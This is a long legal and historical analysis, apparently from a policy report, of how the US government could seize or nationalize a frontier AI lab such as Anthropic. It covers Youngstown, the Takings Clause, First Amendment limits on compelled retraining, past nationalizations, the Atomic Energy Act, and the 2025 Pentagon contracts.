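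Eminent domain is the power to take property for public use in return for compensation. The general federal statutes for such takings, called condemnation statutes, cover land and buildings. An agency could perhaps use them to take a data center, but they do not cover corporate shares or a file of model weights. Porcaro's idea of taking only Anthropic's controlling stock would therefore probably need a new act of Congress. Another statute lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment, but it does not require a company to hand over trade secrets.

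The table shows which of the five decision rights each law could give the government.

| Power | Decision rights it could reach | Could it transfer a whole American lab? |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Some permitted uses; use of compute | No |
| DPA Title III | A share of profits, if the company sells equity | Only with the owners' consent and enough money |
| IEEPA | Some releases and uses abroad | No |
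| Export controls | Release, through licenses | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | None directly; it limits publication | No |
| Plant seizure | Control of facilities for a time | No |
| Existing condemnation statutes | None directly; they cover land and buildings | No |

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allows the government to take title to foreign-owned property, including shares, during a declared war. In 1942 the government used this power to take over General Aniline & Film, a German-controlled chemical company in the United States. The law could cover a foreign-owned lab, but not one owned mainly by Americans. The government would need new legislation to take over all of OpenAI or Anthropic against the owners' wishes.

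## Constitutional limits on a US takeover

Congress could pass a law to take over a lab, but a president who thought the danger was urgent might act without one. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 without authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which is still the leading case on presidential seizures of private companies.

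### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body whose proposals the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a national strike for April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed a strike would leave them short of weapons. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress took no action.

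The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which reprints the justices' opinions, a district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, an appeals court suspended that order the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on May 12. On June 2 the Court ruled that the seizure was unconstitutional, by six votes to three according to Annenberg Classroom.

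Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers relied on no statute and admitted that he had not met the conditions in the existing seizure laws. They called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants during strikes. Black also denied that the commander in chief could take private property to keep factories running, calling that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

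Justice William Douglas also argued that seizing a plant is a taking of property, so the government must pay for it, and only Congress can raise the funds. He concluded that only Congress could authorize a seizure or approve one afterward. For a lab worth more than $1 trillion, this is also a practical obstacle, because no president has that much money to spend without Congress.

Courts now rely most on the opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but measured a president's power by its relation to Congress:

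- **Authorized by Congress.** The president's power is at its greatest. A court will presume that the action is valid, and if it fails, the usual reason is that the whole federal government lacks the power.
- **Congress silent.** The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Events may decide such cases more than legal theory does.
- **Against the will of Congress.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress has no authority over the matter.

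Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already set out ways to obtain supplies and settle strikes, and Truman had chosen a different one.

### Three ways to take over a lab

A president who seized a lab by executive order alone would probably argue that Congress has been silent on seizing AI developers. Jackson's reasoning makes that argument difficult. He treated the conditions in existing seizure laws as evidence of what Congress wanted, and the two plant-seizure laws still in force also set conditions. The lapse of the DPA's requisition power also weakens the argument, though the president could reply that letting a power expire is a weaker signal than voting one down, as Congress did in 1947. Even so, an order that bypassed the remaining statutes would closely resemble Truman's.

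If the president instead relied on a stretched reading of the DPA, the case would depend on the statute's text. A court that accepted the reading would treat the takeover as authorized by Congress; otherwise, it would probably find that the president had ignored limits Congress wrote into the act. *Youngstown* gives little guidance on how generously to read the text, because Truman's lawyers did not claim that a statute covered the seizure. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. Installing officials to run a lab would go far beyond such access.

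If Congress authorized a takeover by law, the objection that defeated Truman would no longer apply. Jackson supposed that "no one would doubt" the power of Congress to take over war supply as a government enterprise, and Black agreed that Congress could authorize the taking of private property. The duty to pay for seized property, the protection of speech, fair procedure and the ban on forced labor would still limit both Congress and the president.

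### When the government must pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment seldom prevents the government from taking private property for public use, but it requires the government to pay "just compensation".

Model weights probably count as property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a mathematical training process produces the weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define. The remaining option is trade secret law. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets where state law treats them as property.

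Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides, and it objected to letting the Environmental Protection Agency use the data to judge other companies' applications. The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. A statute guaranteed secrecy for data submitted from October 1972 to September 1978, so using that data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before or after those dates, because Monsanto had no such guarantee.

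A lab that gave its weights to government testers under a promise of secrecy would therefore have a strong claim if officials passed them to a rival in a merged national project. Congress could weaken such claims by announcing in advance that the state may use any weights that license applicants submit, though Musser notes that some scholars think the government cannot make a company give up property in exchange for a license. The Court also held that Monsanto should seek payment afterward and could not block the program. A lab would probably be limited to seeking payment too if Congress had authorized the seizure of its weights.

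When the government seizes a business temporarily, it may owe the owner more than rent. In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, kept most of its 180 employees and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. With no other plant, the company lost its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government owed a fair rent for the plant, which a jury had set at $70,000 a year, plus the cost of unusual damage. By five votes to four, it also let the company seek payment for the value of its customer relationships during the occupation, if it could prove that value with solid evidence. The dissenters objected to paying for the owner's loss when the Army had gained nothing from the customer lists.

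The US government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine from May to October 1943, during a dispute with the miners, and the mine lost $36,128.96 in that time. The lower court awarded the company only $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation. The Supreme Court upheld the award, finding that the government had become "engaged in the mining business". The case suggests that if the government took over an AI lab, it would owe the owners for losses caused by its own decisions, such as moving chips from paying customers to military work, but not for losses the lab would have made anyway.

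Regulation can also amount to a taking, though courts seldom find that it does. The main test comes from the Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost a challenge to a landmarks law that stopped it from building an office tower above the station. Courts consider the economic damage to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A lab that needed a license to release a model would still own the weights and could sell its older models. Investors would also struggle to claim surprise, because Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government action could reduce revenue.

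Such claims are even harder to win in wartime. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free workers and equipment, without occupying the mines. The owners sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958. A wartime order to stop training a model would closely resemble the 1942 order. Claims over forced publication are the exception. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, Musser reports, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason, which makes it hard to predict how a court would treat a law requiring a lab to publish its weights.

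### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic's target valuation, $1.4 trillion in Porcaro's 2026 article, gives a rough idea of what a takeover could cost. Buying the whole company at that price would take about 27% of the federal government's fiscal year 2025 revenue of about $5.2 trillion. The government would also take on the company's cloud commitments, although the company's sales would cover part of that cost.

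| What the government takes | Assumption | Compensation | Share of 2025 federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Target valuation | $1.4 trillion | 27% |
| 51% of every class of stock | No extra payment for control | $714 billion | 14% |
| Whole company for one year | Rent of 10% of its value | $140 billion | 2.7% |
| Weights, leaving the company no copy | One year of sales at the pace of early 2026 | $33 billion at most | 0.6% |
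| A copy of the weights, for government use only | Price of a comparable license | Unknown, probably far less | Below 0.6% |

The 10% rent is only an illustration. A court would ask what a tenant would have paid, which might be much less for a company that earns little profit. The *Kimball* rule could also undercompensate the owners, because the Court refused to measure a temporary taking by the fall in the company's value. If the government held Anthropic for two years and returned a company worth $600 billion, the owners would have lost $800 billion and would receive $280 billion in rent. They could claim the value of customers lost during those two years, but probably not in later years. Owners of an AI developer are especially likely to be undercompensated because, as Schneier points out, frontier models lose their value within months, so a lab that missed two years of research would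 return to the market far behind.

The same rapid decline lowers the price of the weights. The $33 billion in the table is twice Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 and does not account for the cost of serving customers or growth in sales. The government would owe more for publishing the weights than for keeping a secret copy, because publication would let competitors use them too.

A majority stake might cost less than $714 billion if the state took only the voting stock, as Porcaro suggests. The remaining shareholders could sue if the government then ran the company for military purposes and their shares fell. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), argues that Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock without payment would violate the Takings Clause even if Congress enacted it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that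 calling the transfer a tax would not change this. Sanders replies that the companies built their models from other people's work, mostly without permission or payment. Courts have not treated a moral claim of this kind as a substitute for compensation, though it may be a good reason to tax AI companies heavily.

### Compelled retraining and free speech

The government might want a lab to change a model's values as well as hand over the model. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that an order to change the values would be unconstitutional under *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs.

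Özden, then a law student at Cornell, compares Claude to the designer's websites. Anthropic's employees write a long document of values, called a constitution, and train the model on it. They also decide how often the model should refuse and when to stop training. Özden argues that the finished model is therefore an expressive work, and that an order to rewrite the constitution and retrain Claude would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. A court could accept this argument without deciding whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. A ruling that they are could make the company liable for defamatory answers.

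In a brief supporting Anthropic, the free speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies make the broader argument that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. The Cato Institute compares Claude's responses to media that human editors have selected. Anthropic's own two lawsuits, which AEI describes, rest mainly on a claim that the Pentagon punished the company for its views.

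These theories would produce different results. Özden points out that if only a model's outputs are speech, the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the weights. The company would not be speaking, because the Pentagon would be running the model. If the training itself is speech, that order would fail too.

There are good replies to both theories. In *303 Creative* the parties had agreed that the websites were expressive, and the government would not concede this about a model that selects targets or sorts surveillance data. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of licensing rules, finds that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. Rozenshtein notes that some justices have also questioned how far free speech protection extends to algorithms. Even if a court accepted that training is speech, the government could argue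 that national defense justified the order.

Özden also considers the objection that free speech protection for training would make it nearly impossible to regulate dangerous models. Özden answers that lawmakers can regulate conduct. A company could comply with a law against robots that kill people by using a physical lock or a software filter, whereas a law against training a robot to kill would target the model's values. Özden accepts that a law companies could obey only by retraining would face closer scrutiny.

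The argument is strongest against an order requiring Anthropic's staff to retrain Claude. It gives little protection against an order to deliver the existing model without contractual limits, since the company would not have to create anything. It would also do little to stop the government from taking the weights and having its own engineers retrain them.

### Fair procedure and the right to quit

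The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". A lab would normally be entitled to notice of the government's reasons and a chance to contest them before a neutral decision-maker. Courts allow officials to act first and hold the hearing later when delay would be dangerous, so an agency could probably secure a data center during a cyberattack. A takeover law that named a single company might also face a challenge as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial. Full compensation would make it harder to call the takeover a punishment.

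The government cannot seize researchers the way it can seize model weights. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime for a worker to leave a job after taking an advance on his wages. The steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), did not give presidents any power over workers either. Justice Jackson's concurrence denied that the military could, without legal authority, seize "persons or property" because it considered them essential. Truman's order seizing the mills recognized the steelworkers' right to bargain collectively.

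The government would have some legal power over the staff of a seized lab. In 1947, the Supreme Court treated seized coal mines as government facilities and upheld fines against a miners' union that had defied a court order against striking. Officials could similarly ask a court to stop an organized walkout at a seized lab, but each researcher could still resign. The government could prosecute former employees who disclosed secrets, but it could not force them to do research.

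Conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a military draft is not involuntary servitude, so Congress could in principle draft AI researchers. The power to draft people into the armed forces expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. It is unclear whether a court would accept a draft designed to staff one research program, and drafted researchers could still choose to do no more than their orders required.

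### Courts in a declared emergency

The precedents are a weak guide to an emergency graver than a steel strike, because five of the nine justices either supported Truman's seizure of the steel mills or left room for one in a worse crisis. Three voted to uphold it. Justice Tom Clark voted against it but wrote that presidents have "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency" if Congress has not prescribed a procedure. Justice Harold Burton, who also voted against it, distinguished the strike from "an imminent invasion or threatened attack".

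Later judges could rule for or against a takeover. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026, but no war was threatening the country at the time. In 1944, during a world war, it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it has since repudiated. The government's duty to compensate owners may also weaken in wartime. The Army destroyed oil facilities in Manila in 1941 to keep them from advancing Japanese forces, and the Court later held that the government owed the owners nothing for the facilities. By the same reasoning, the government might owe a lab nothing if it deleted the lab's weights to prevent an enemy from stealing them.

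Even a fast court ruling might come too late to fully undo the seizure of an AI lab. The steel companies won in 55 days and got their mills back. At an AI lab, officials could copy the weights within hours of entering the building. A judge could order them to destroy the copies, but neither the judge nor the lab could reliably check that they had.

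## Past US takeovers: railroads, wartime plants and atomic energy

The US government took over private companies in both world wars, in the Korean War and after the financial crash of 2008. In 1946 Congress also reserved a new technology, atomic energy, for the state. Thomas Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* surveys the takeovers of existing firms. Hanna describes himself as generally sympathetic to public ownership and mostly avoids judging whether each takeover worked. Anyone weighing a takeover of an AI lab needs to know each case's legal basis, who ran the business day to day, what the owners received, how the business fared and how government control ended.

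### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads employed about two million people and made up about one-twelfth of the economy. Their owners first tried to coordinate wartime traffic voluntarily through a Railway War Board. By early November, more than 180,000 loaded cars had piled up at East Coast ports, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). The board then ordered the companies to share locomotives, cars and terminals east of Chicago. A week later the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, advised Congress that voluntary measures could never do enough. It proposed either suspending most antitrust laws so that the railroads could operate as one, or having the government take them over.

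President Wilson took possession of the railroads in the last week of December 1917 under an August 1916 Army funding law that let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Congress settled the terms in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. Wilson had the statutory backing that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became director general of the railroads. He knew the government could not direct two million workers by itself, so he divided the system into seven regions and put experienced railroad managers in charge. The managers became federal employees, and McAdoo told them to set aside their loyalty to their old companies.

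The Federal Control Act capped each railroad's annual compensation at its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could receive up to $10 million a year, however much traffic it carried. If it then earned $13 million under federal control, the government kept the extra $3 million. If it earned $6 million, the government made up the missing $4 million. The government also had to return the property in substantially the same condition as when it took over. Hanna cites the law professor William Ross, who found that most railroads thought the payment fair or even generous because those three years had been prosperous. The legal challenges that many people expected never came.

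This formula would work badly for an AI lab, because labs have short histories and fast-growing sales. A lab that lost $6 billion, lost $4 billion and then earned $1 billion would have an average loss of $3 billion, so it would receive nothing. Congress anticipated a similar problem with some railroads and let the president agree on another sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair. Every frontier lab could claim that exception, and the government and the lab would end up bargaining over growth forecasts.

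Under McAdoo, the Railroad Administration shared freight cars across the network, ignored shippers' chosen routes when others were faster, and let railroads use each other's tracks. It also ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 engines for $380 million, according to the History channel's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. Wages rose, and railroad workers gained formal recognition of the eight-hour day.

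James Davis, a later director general, reported to President Coolidge that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months of federal control, according to Time. The government had also guaranteed the railroads' earnings for six months after it returned them, which cost another $536 million. The railroads claimed $768 million more for poor maintenance. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Railroad Administration, U.S*, the government instead spent the $1.12 billion mostly on improvements and equipment. Davis's account is probably more reliable, because his office was settling the bills.

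The deficit is weak evidence that officials run railroads badly. The government had promised the owners the profits of a prosperous period while it raised the workers' wages, so part of the loss was money passed to owners and workers. Private managers also did worse at first. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921), operating costs took up 85.25% of revenue in 1919, under federal control, and 93.59% in 1920, when the railroads were in private hands for ten months. The large railroads' net earnings fell from $516 million to $62 million.

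In the Federal Control Act, Congress required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty and declared the law emergency legislation that set no future policy. McAdoo asked for five more years, Financial History reports. The railroad unions supported the Plumb Plan, under which the government would have bought the railroads and given workers, officials and the public equal seats on the board. Congress rejected the plan, and the owners regained control on March 1, 1920. The Railroad Administration then spent years settling accounts, and the government did not abolish it until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

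The Navy's wartime takeover of radio had a more lasting effect on ownership. In 1917 radio was a young technology with obvious military value, as frontier AI is now. The Navy took over about 50 commercial stations, closed the others, and bought patents and equipment from two leading companies. After the war Congress refused to make naval control permanent. But Hanna writes that the Navy would not return the industry to its former owners because of their foreign connections, and instead transferred it to a new American company, RCA, which had close ties to General Electric. A lab with large foreign shareholders could also end up with new owners, even if Congress promised that a takeover would be temporary.

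### Plant seizures in the Second World War

The government seized companies far more often in the Second World War. Counts differ because one order could cover thousands of sites. Lawfare, a website on national security law, counts more than four dozen seizures during labor disputes. Hanna's list for the war has 64 entries, one covering about 3,300 coal mines and another covering 565 railroads. John Blackman's book on presidential seizures lists 71. In the last three months of the war, the government took over about one plant a week.

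Most seizures followed labor disputes because strikes were the most likely cause of stoppages at weapons plants. Early in 1942 President Roosevelt revived the National War Labor Board to rule on disputes between unions and employers. If either side defied a ruling, the board could refer the case to the president, who could seize the business. The legal basis for some early seizure orders was uncertain. In June 1943, responding to about 1,200 strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith–Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto. It let the president seize plants that could be useful for war production (National WWII Museum, *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*).

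Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, tested how far this power went. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, opposed the board's authority on principle. According to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*, in April 1944 he was defying an order to recognize a union whose 12,000 members were on strike. Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago operations, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The department soon withdrew after workers voted in a union election.

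Avery continued to defy the board, so in December the War Department took over Montgomery Ward properties in seven states. The company lost in a federal appeals court, and the government returned the business in 1945 before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The War Labor Disputes Act lapsed after the war, but the seizure remains a useful precedent for how a wartime government may treat an executive who refuses its terms. Roosevelt described the company's conduct as a strike by an employer against the government. Officials could describe a lab that withheld its model from the military the same way, although Avery was defying a board's ruling and a lab might only be declining a contract.

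A government department took formal charge of each seized business but often relied on the existing managers. When Roosevelt seized the railroads in December 1943, the Army made railroad presidents colonels and put them in charge of regions. It raised wages, changed little else and returned the railroads after 19 days.

The government could also be much harsher. In 1918, when the gunmaker Smith & Wesson refused to reinstate workers it had fired for joining a union, the War Department ran its factory through a government-owned corporation, which kept the workers outside civil service rules, and limited the company to a profit of $1. Smith & Wesson later recovered 30% of what it claimed. After the Second World War, owners who disagreed with the government over payment had to sue, as in the *Kimball* and *Pewee* cases.

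Seizure did not always end labor disputes. Coal miners went on strike in government-run mines in 1943. In Philadelphia, white transit workers stopped work in August 1944 because the transit company was about to let Black employees operate its vehicles. The Army took over the system, sent in troops and threatened to fire strikers. It resumed training Black operators and returned the system within about two weeks. The government succeeded there because others could do the strikers' work if they refused to return, but few people could replace the researchers at a frontier lab.

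The government kept enemy-owned companies much longer. Its wartime custodian of foreign property took control of 17 companies worth about $195 million in total, including the chemical maker General Aniline & Film. It owned them for a median of seven years, and General Aniline until 1965. Hanna finds that most did quite well financially, even though the government replaced most directors at many of them. They are the best evidence in his survey that a state can own a technical business for years without ruining it. But their products were well established, and the government did not have to compete at the frontier of a fast-moving field.

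### AIG and General Motors

In 2008 and 2009 the companies came to the government because they were running out of money. The Federal Reserve gave the insurer AIG emergency loans, and the government took a 77.9% stake in return. The Federal Reserve put this stake in a trust and appointed three trustees from the private financial sector, who had full power to vote and sell the shares. AIG's managers still ran the business day to day. Private shareholders kept about 22%, and the government sold its last shares in 2012.

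General Motors first received $13.4 billion from a rescue fund that Congress had created for the financial system. The Obama administration then required the company's chairman, Rick Wagoner, to resign as a condition of further help. In June 2009 GM filed for bankruptcy, and the Treasury lent it $30.1 billion. A new company bought the parts of the business worth keeping in a court-approved sale. The US government owned 60.8% of the new company, a union health fund 17.5%, Canada and Ontario 11.7%, and creditors the remaining 10%. The old company's shareholders received nothing. The government sold its last shares in 2013 and lost about $10 billion to $11 billion on the rescue of the car industry.

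These rescues avoided the constitutional problems of a seizure because the companies agreed to the terms. A government could take over an AI lab in the same way if investors stopped funding it, which is the situation Schneier has in mind. If Anthropic failed, for example, a new state-owned company could buy its weights in a bankruptcy sale and hire its staff without taking on all of its cloud commitments. The cloud companies would bear much of the loss, though they could demand better terms because the new company would still need their chips.

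The rescues also show that the size of a government's stake is a poor indicator of its control. The government owned 36% of Citigroup but agreed to vote its shares in the same proportions as other shareholders, except on certain matters such as the election of directors. At Chrysler, the US and Canadian governments together owned only 13%, yet Hanna concludes that Washington controlled the restructuring because it supplied the money and negotiated the deal.

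### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The nearest US precedent for a state monopoly on a dangerous technology is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which President Truman signed on August 1, a year after the first atomic bombs. The Army's Manhattan Project had developed those bombs during the war. The act transferred the project's property to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent.

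The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, which meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material it found could sustain a powerful nuclear chain reaction. Private owners received just compensation for what it took. The commission could lend small amounts to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon. Companies could still mine uranium ore, though they needed a license to transfer it.

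The act also made the commission the sole owner of plants that produced fissionable material. Anyone else who owned one risked five years in prison, or execution if they intended to harm the United States. Research facilities were exempt if they could not produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time".

Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission hire a company or university to run its plants, but the contractor had to accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's security rules and get permission before subcontracting any work. The University of California, for example, ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The national laboratories still work this way.

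The secrecy rules covered private inventors as well as government staff. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the commission cleared it for publication. This information was therefore secret from the moment someone created it. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Anyone who needed access through a contract or license had to wait for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate their character, associations and loyalty. Manhattan Project staff could keep working while the FBI investigated them.

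Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It revoked existing ones and compensated their owners. Inventors had 60 days to report such inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission could also license patents for civilian uses, and the owners received royalties.

Several provisions limited the military and the commission. The armed forces could object to the commission's decisions through a liaison committee, but the president had the final word. The commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party, oversaw the program. The commission also had to refuse or restrict licenses that would foster a monopoly.

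Civilian control weakened. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military held nearly all the weapons, but only the president could authorize their use, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies build and own reactors under construction permits and licenses, with a right to hearings and judicial review. They could not own nuclear fuel until 1964. In 1974 Congress dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between a regulator and a research agency, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*.

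### An atomic energy act for AI

A law modeled on the 1946 act would give an AI commission title to the weights of the most capable models, and companies could hold them only with its permission. The law would first need to define which models it covered. Chemists can test whether a metal contains plutonium, but no comparable test shows that a set of weights is dangerous. Congress could use the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from Biden's reporting order, but this would cover some harmless models and miss efficient ones with dangerous capabilities. The government would also have to buy weights that private investors had paid to create, whereas in 1946 it already owned nearly all the fissionable material.

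Weights are also much harder to control than plutonium. If someone steals plutonium, the owner can discover that some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. The 1946 act required the commission to take material back from users who ignored safety standards, but no agency could recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded. US ownership would not stop a foreign lab from publishing its own weights. The rule on small quantities has no direct equivalent for weights because a copy contains the whole model. The closest substitute would be to keep the weights on a state-run server and let researchers send questions to the model.

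The rules for production plants would fit large computing clusters better, because clusters are expensive, visible and dependent on power supplies. Congress could also copy the exemption for small facilities. Suppose it exempted clusters that needed more than six months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit would be about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly one-sixteenth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. In practice, clusters run below their theoretical speed, and a developer could split its training among several of them.

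Civilian use makes state ownership of clusters much harder. A uranium enrichment plant in 1946 had almost no use outside the government's program, but the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions and run a bank's software. The state would have to either take over commercial services or exempt clusters that only run finished models, which would require inspectors to verify how each cluster was being used. Cloud companies could also build clusters abroad. The 1946 act barred anyone from producing fissionable material outside the United States, even indirectly, and an AI law would need a similar ban on training abroad.

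A ban on patents would do little to control training methods, which labs seldom patent. The duty to report discoveries within 60 days would matter much more, because it would give the commission a record of every lab's main advances. That record would be useful for a merged national project but also very attractive to spies.

Treating training methods as restricted data would be the most drastic step. A graduate student who found a better way to train a model would hold a state secret and could commit a crime by publishing it. In 1946 the US government had produced much of the relevant nuclear science and kept it secret. But researchers around the world have published the basic methods of modern AI, so an American ban would stop people in the United States from publishing while Chinese researchers continued.

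The courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows automatic secrecy of this kind. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A similar law for AI would probably face a stronger First Amendment challenge, because it would cover academic work with many peaceful uses.

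**Staff clearances** would be easy to write into law but slow to carry out. Anthropic alone employs thousands of people. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let former Manhattan Project staff keep their access because the Army had already granted it, whereas most AI lab employees have never had a government security check. Congress could give them temporary access while the FBI investigated, but any spy among them would keep access too. The 1946 act did not exclude foreigners by nationality, but investigators could still reject AI researchers with close family or professional ties to China, who could then take their knowledge to a rival abroad.

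A civilian commission is the easiest part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to copy. The president could approve military AI work once a year, and a joint committee of Congress could oversee it. But the history of nuclear weapons custody suggests that a civilian commission could keep legal title to the weights while the armed forces ran their own copies with much less outside supervision.

Congress could also adapt the rule that contractors operate state-owned plants, by paying a lab's present managers a fee to run a public cluster. The requirement to approve subcontractors would affect nearly all the lab's work, because outside companies supply its chips, hosting and some of its data.

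The 1946 rules on commercial licenses would be more disruptive for AI. Before the commission could license a new civilian use, it had to report to Congress and wait 90 days, not counting long recesses. Few civilian uses existed then, but a similar wait before each major model release could leave businesses using older models for months while foreign customers bought newer ones from Chinese labs.

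### What the cases can support

| Case | Legal basis | Who ran it day to day | What owners received | Result | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | Army funding law of 1916, then the Federal Control Act | Railroad managers under a federal director general | Up to their average income over three earlier years | Shared equipment; costs $1.12 billion above receipts | Returned after 26 months |
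| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | Presidential orders, then upheld on appeal | Commerce Department, later the War Department | No sum fixed in advance | Chairman kept defying the labor board | Returned in 1945 |
| AIG, 2008 | Federal Reserve loans, with the company's consent | Company managers, with trustees voting the public shares | About 22% of the company | Company survived | Shares sold by 2012 |
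| General Motors, 2009 | Rescue fund and bankruptcy sale | New company's managers | Nothing for the old shareholders | Company survived; large public loss | Shares sold by 2013 |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Act of Congress | Contractors under a civilian commission | Compensation for private material and patents | State monopoly | Licensed private reactors from 1954 |

Hanna describes a "long and rich tradition" of nationalization. Marginal Revolution's *The history of American corporate nationalization* (2025) replies that the Constitution is "hostile to nationalization at a fundamental level", because the duty to pay owners makes takeovers expensive and American corporations are strong enough to defend their right to payment. Both descriptions fit part of the record, since Washington has taken over private firms many times but usually held them briefly and often paid their owners.

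These cases cannot show how likely the government is to take over an AI lab. Hanna selected examples in which ownership or control changed and excluded companies that the government left alone during the same crises. He also quotes a wartime official who recalled about 20 other cases in which the government nearly seized a plant. Estimating the odds would require a list of every crisis in which officials could have taken over a firm, and no one has compiled one for modern technology companies.

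These cases show more about how a takeover might work than about how a state-run lab would perform. Officials seized the railroads within days of the president's order, relied on the people who already ran them and left the hardest questions about money until later. They could do the same at a lab if the staff stayed. Performance is harder to predict because the railroads and factories were expected to do familiar work, while a frontier lab must keep inventing.

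How long the government keeps control seems to depend on why it took over. It returned the railroads and wartime plants because it had wanted to keep them producing through temporary problems such as strikes and congestion. It kept atomic energy because it wanted to stop others from producing weapons, and that danger did not end. This contrast rests on one permanent case, in an industry with almost no private owners to object, but it suggests that a lab seized to supply the military in a war would be more likely to be returned to its owners than one seized because officials thought its models too dangerous for anyone else to hold.

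## Defense contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also gain influence over a company by buying from it, because a customer can demand terms that no statute requires. A supplier that depends on one large customer may find those terms hard to refuse. The Pentagon signed its first large agreements with frontier labs in 2025. By late September 2026, its dispute with Anthropic over one contract clause had led to a government-wide ban, two lawsuits and two federal rulings that partly conflict.

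### The 2025 agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered work to integrate AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives a detailed account of the dispute.

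US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting to get the Top Secret clearance it needed for classified projects. Defense contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The Pentagon therefore could not remove the model quickly, and Anthropic risked losing the contractors' business as well as the Pentagon's if the relationship failed.

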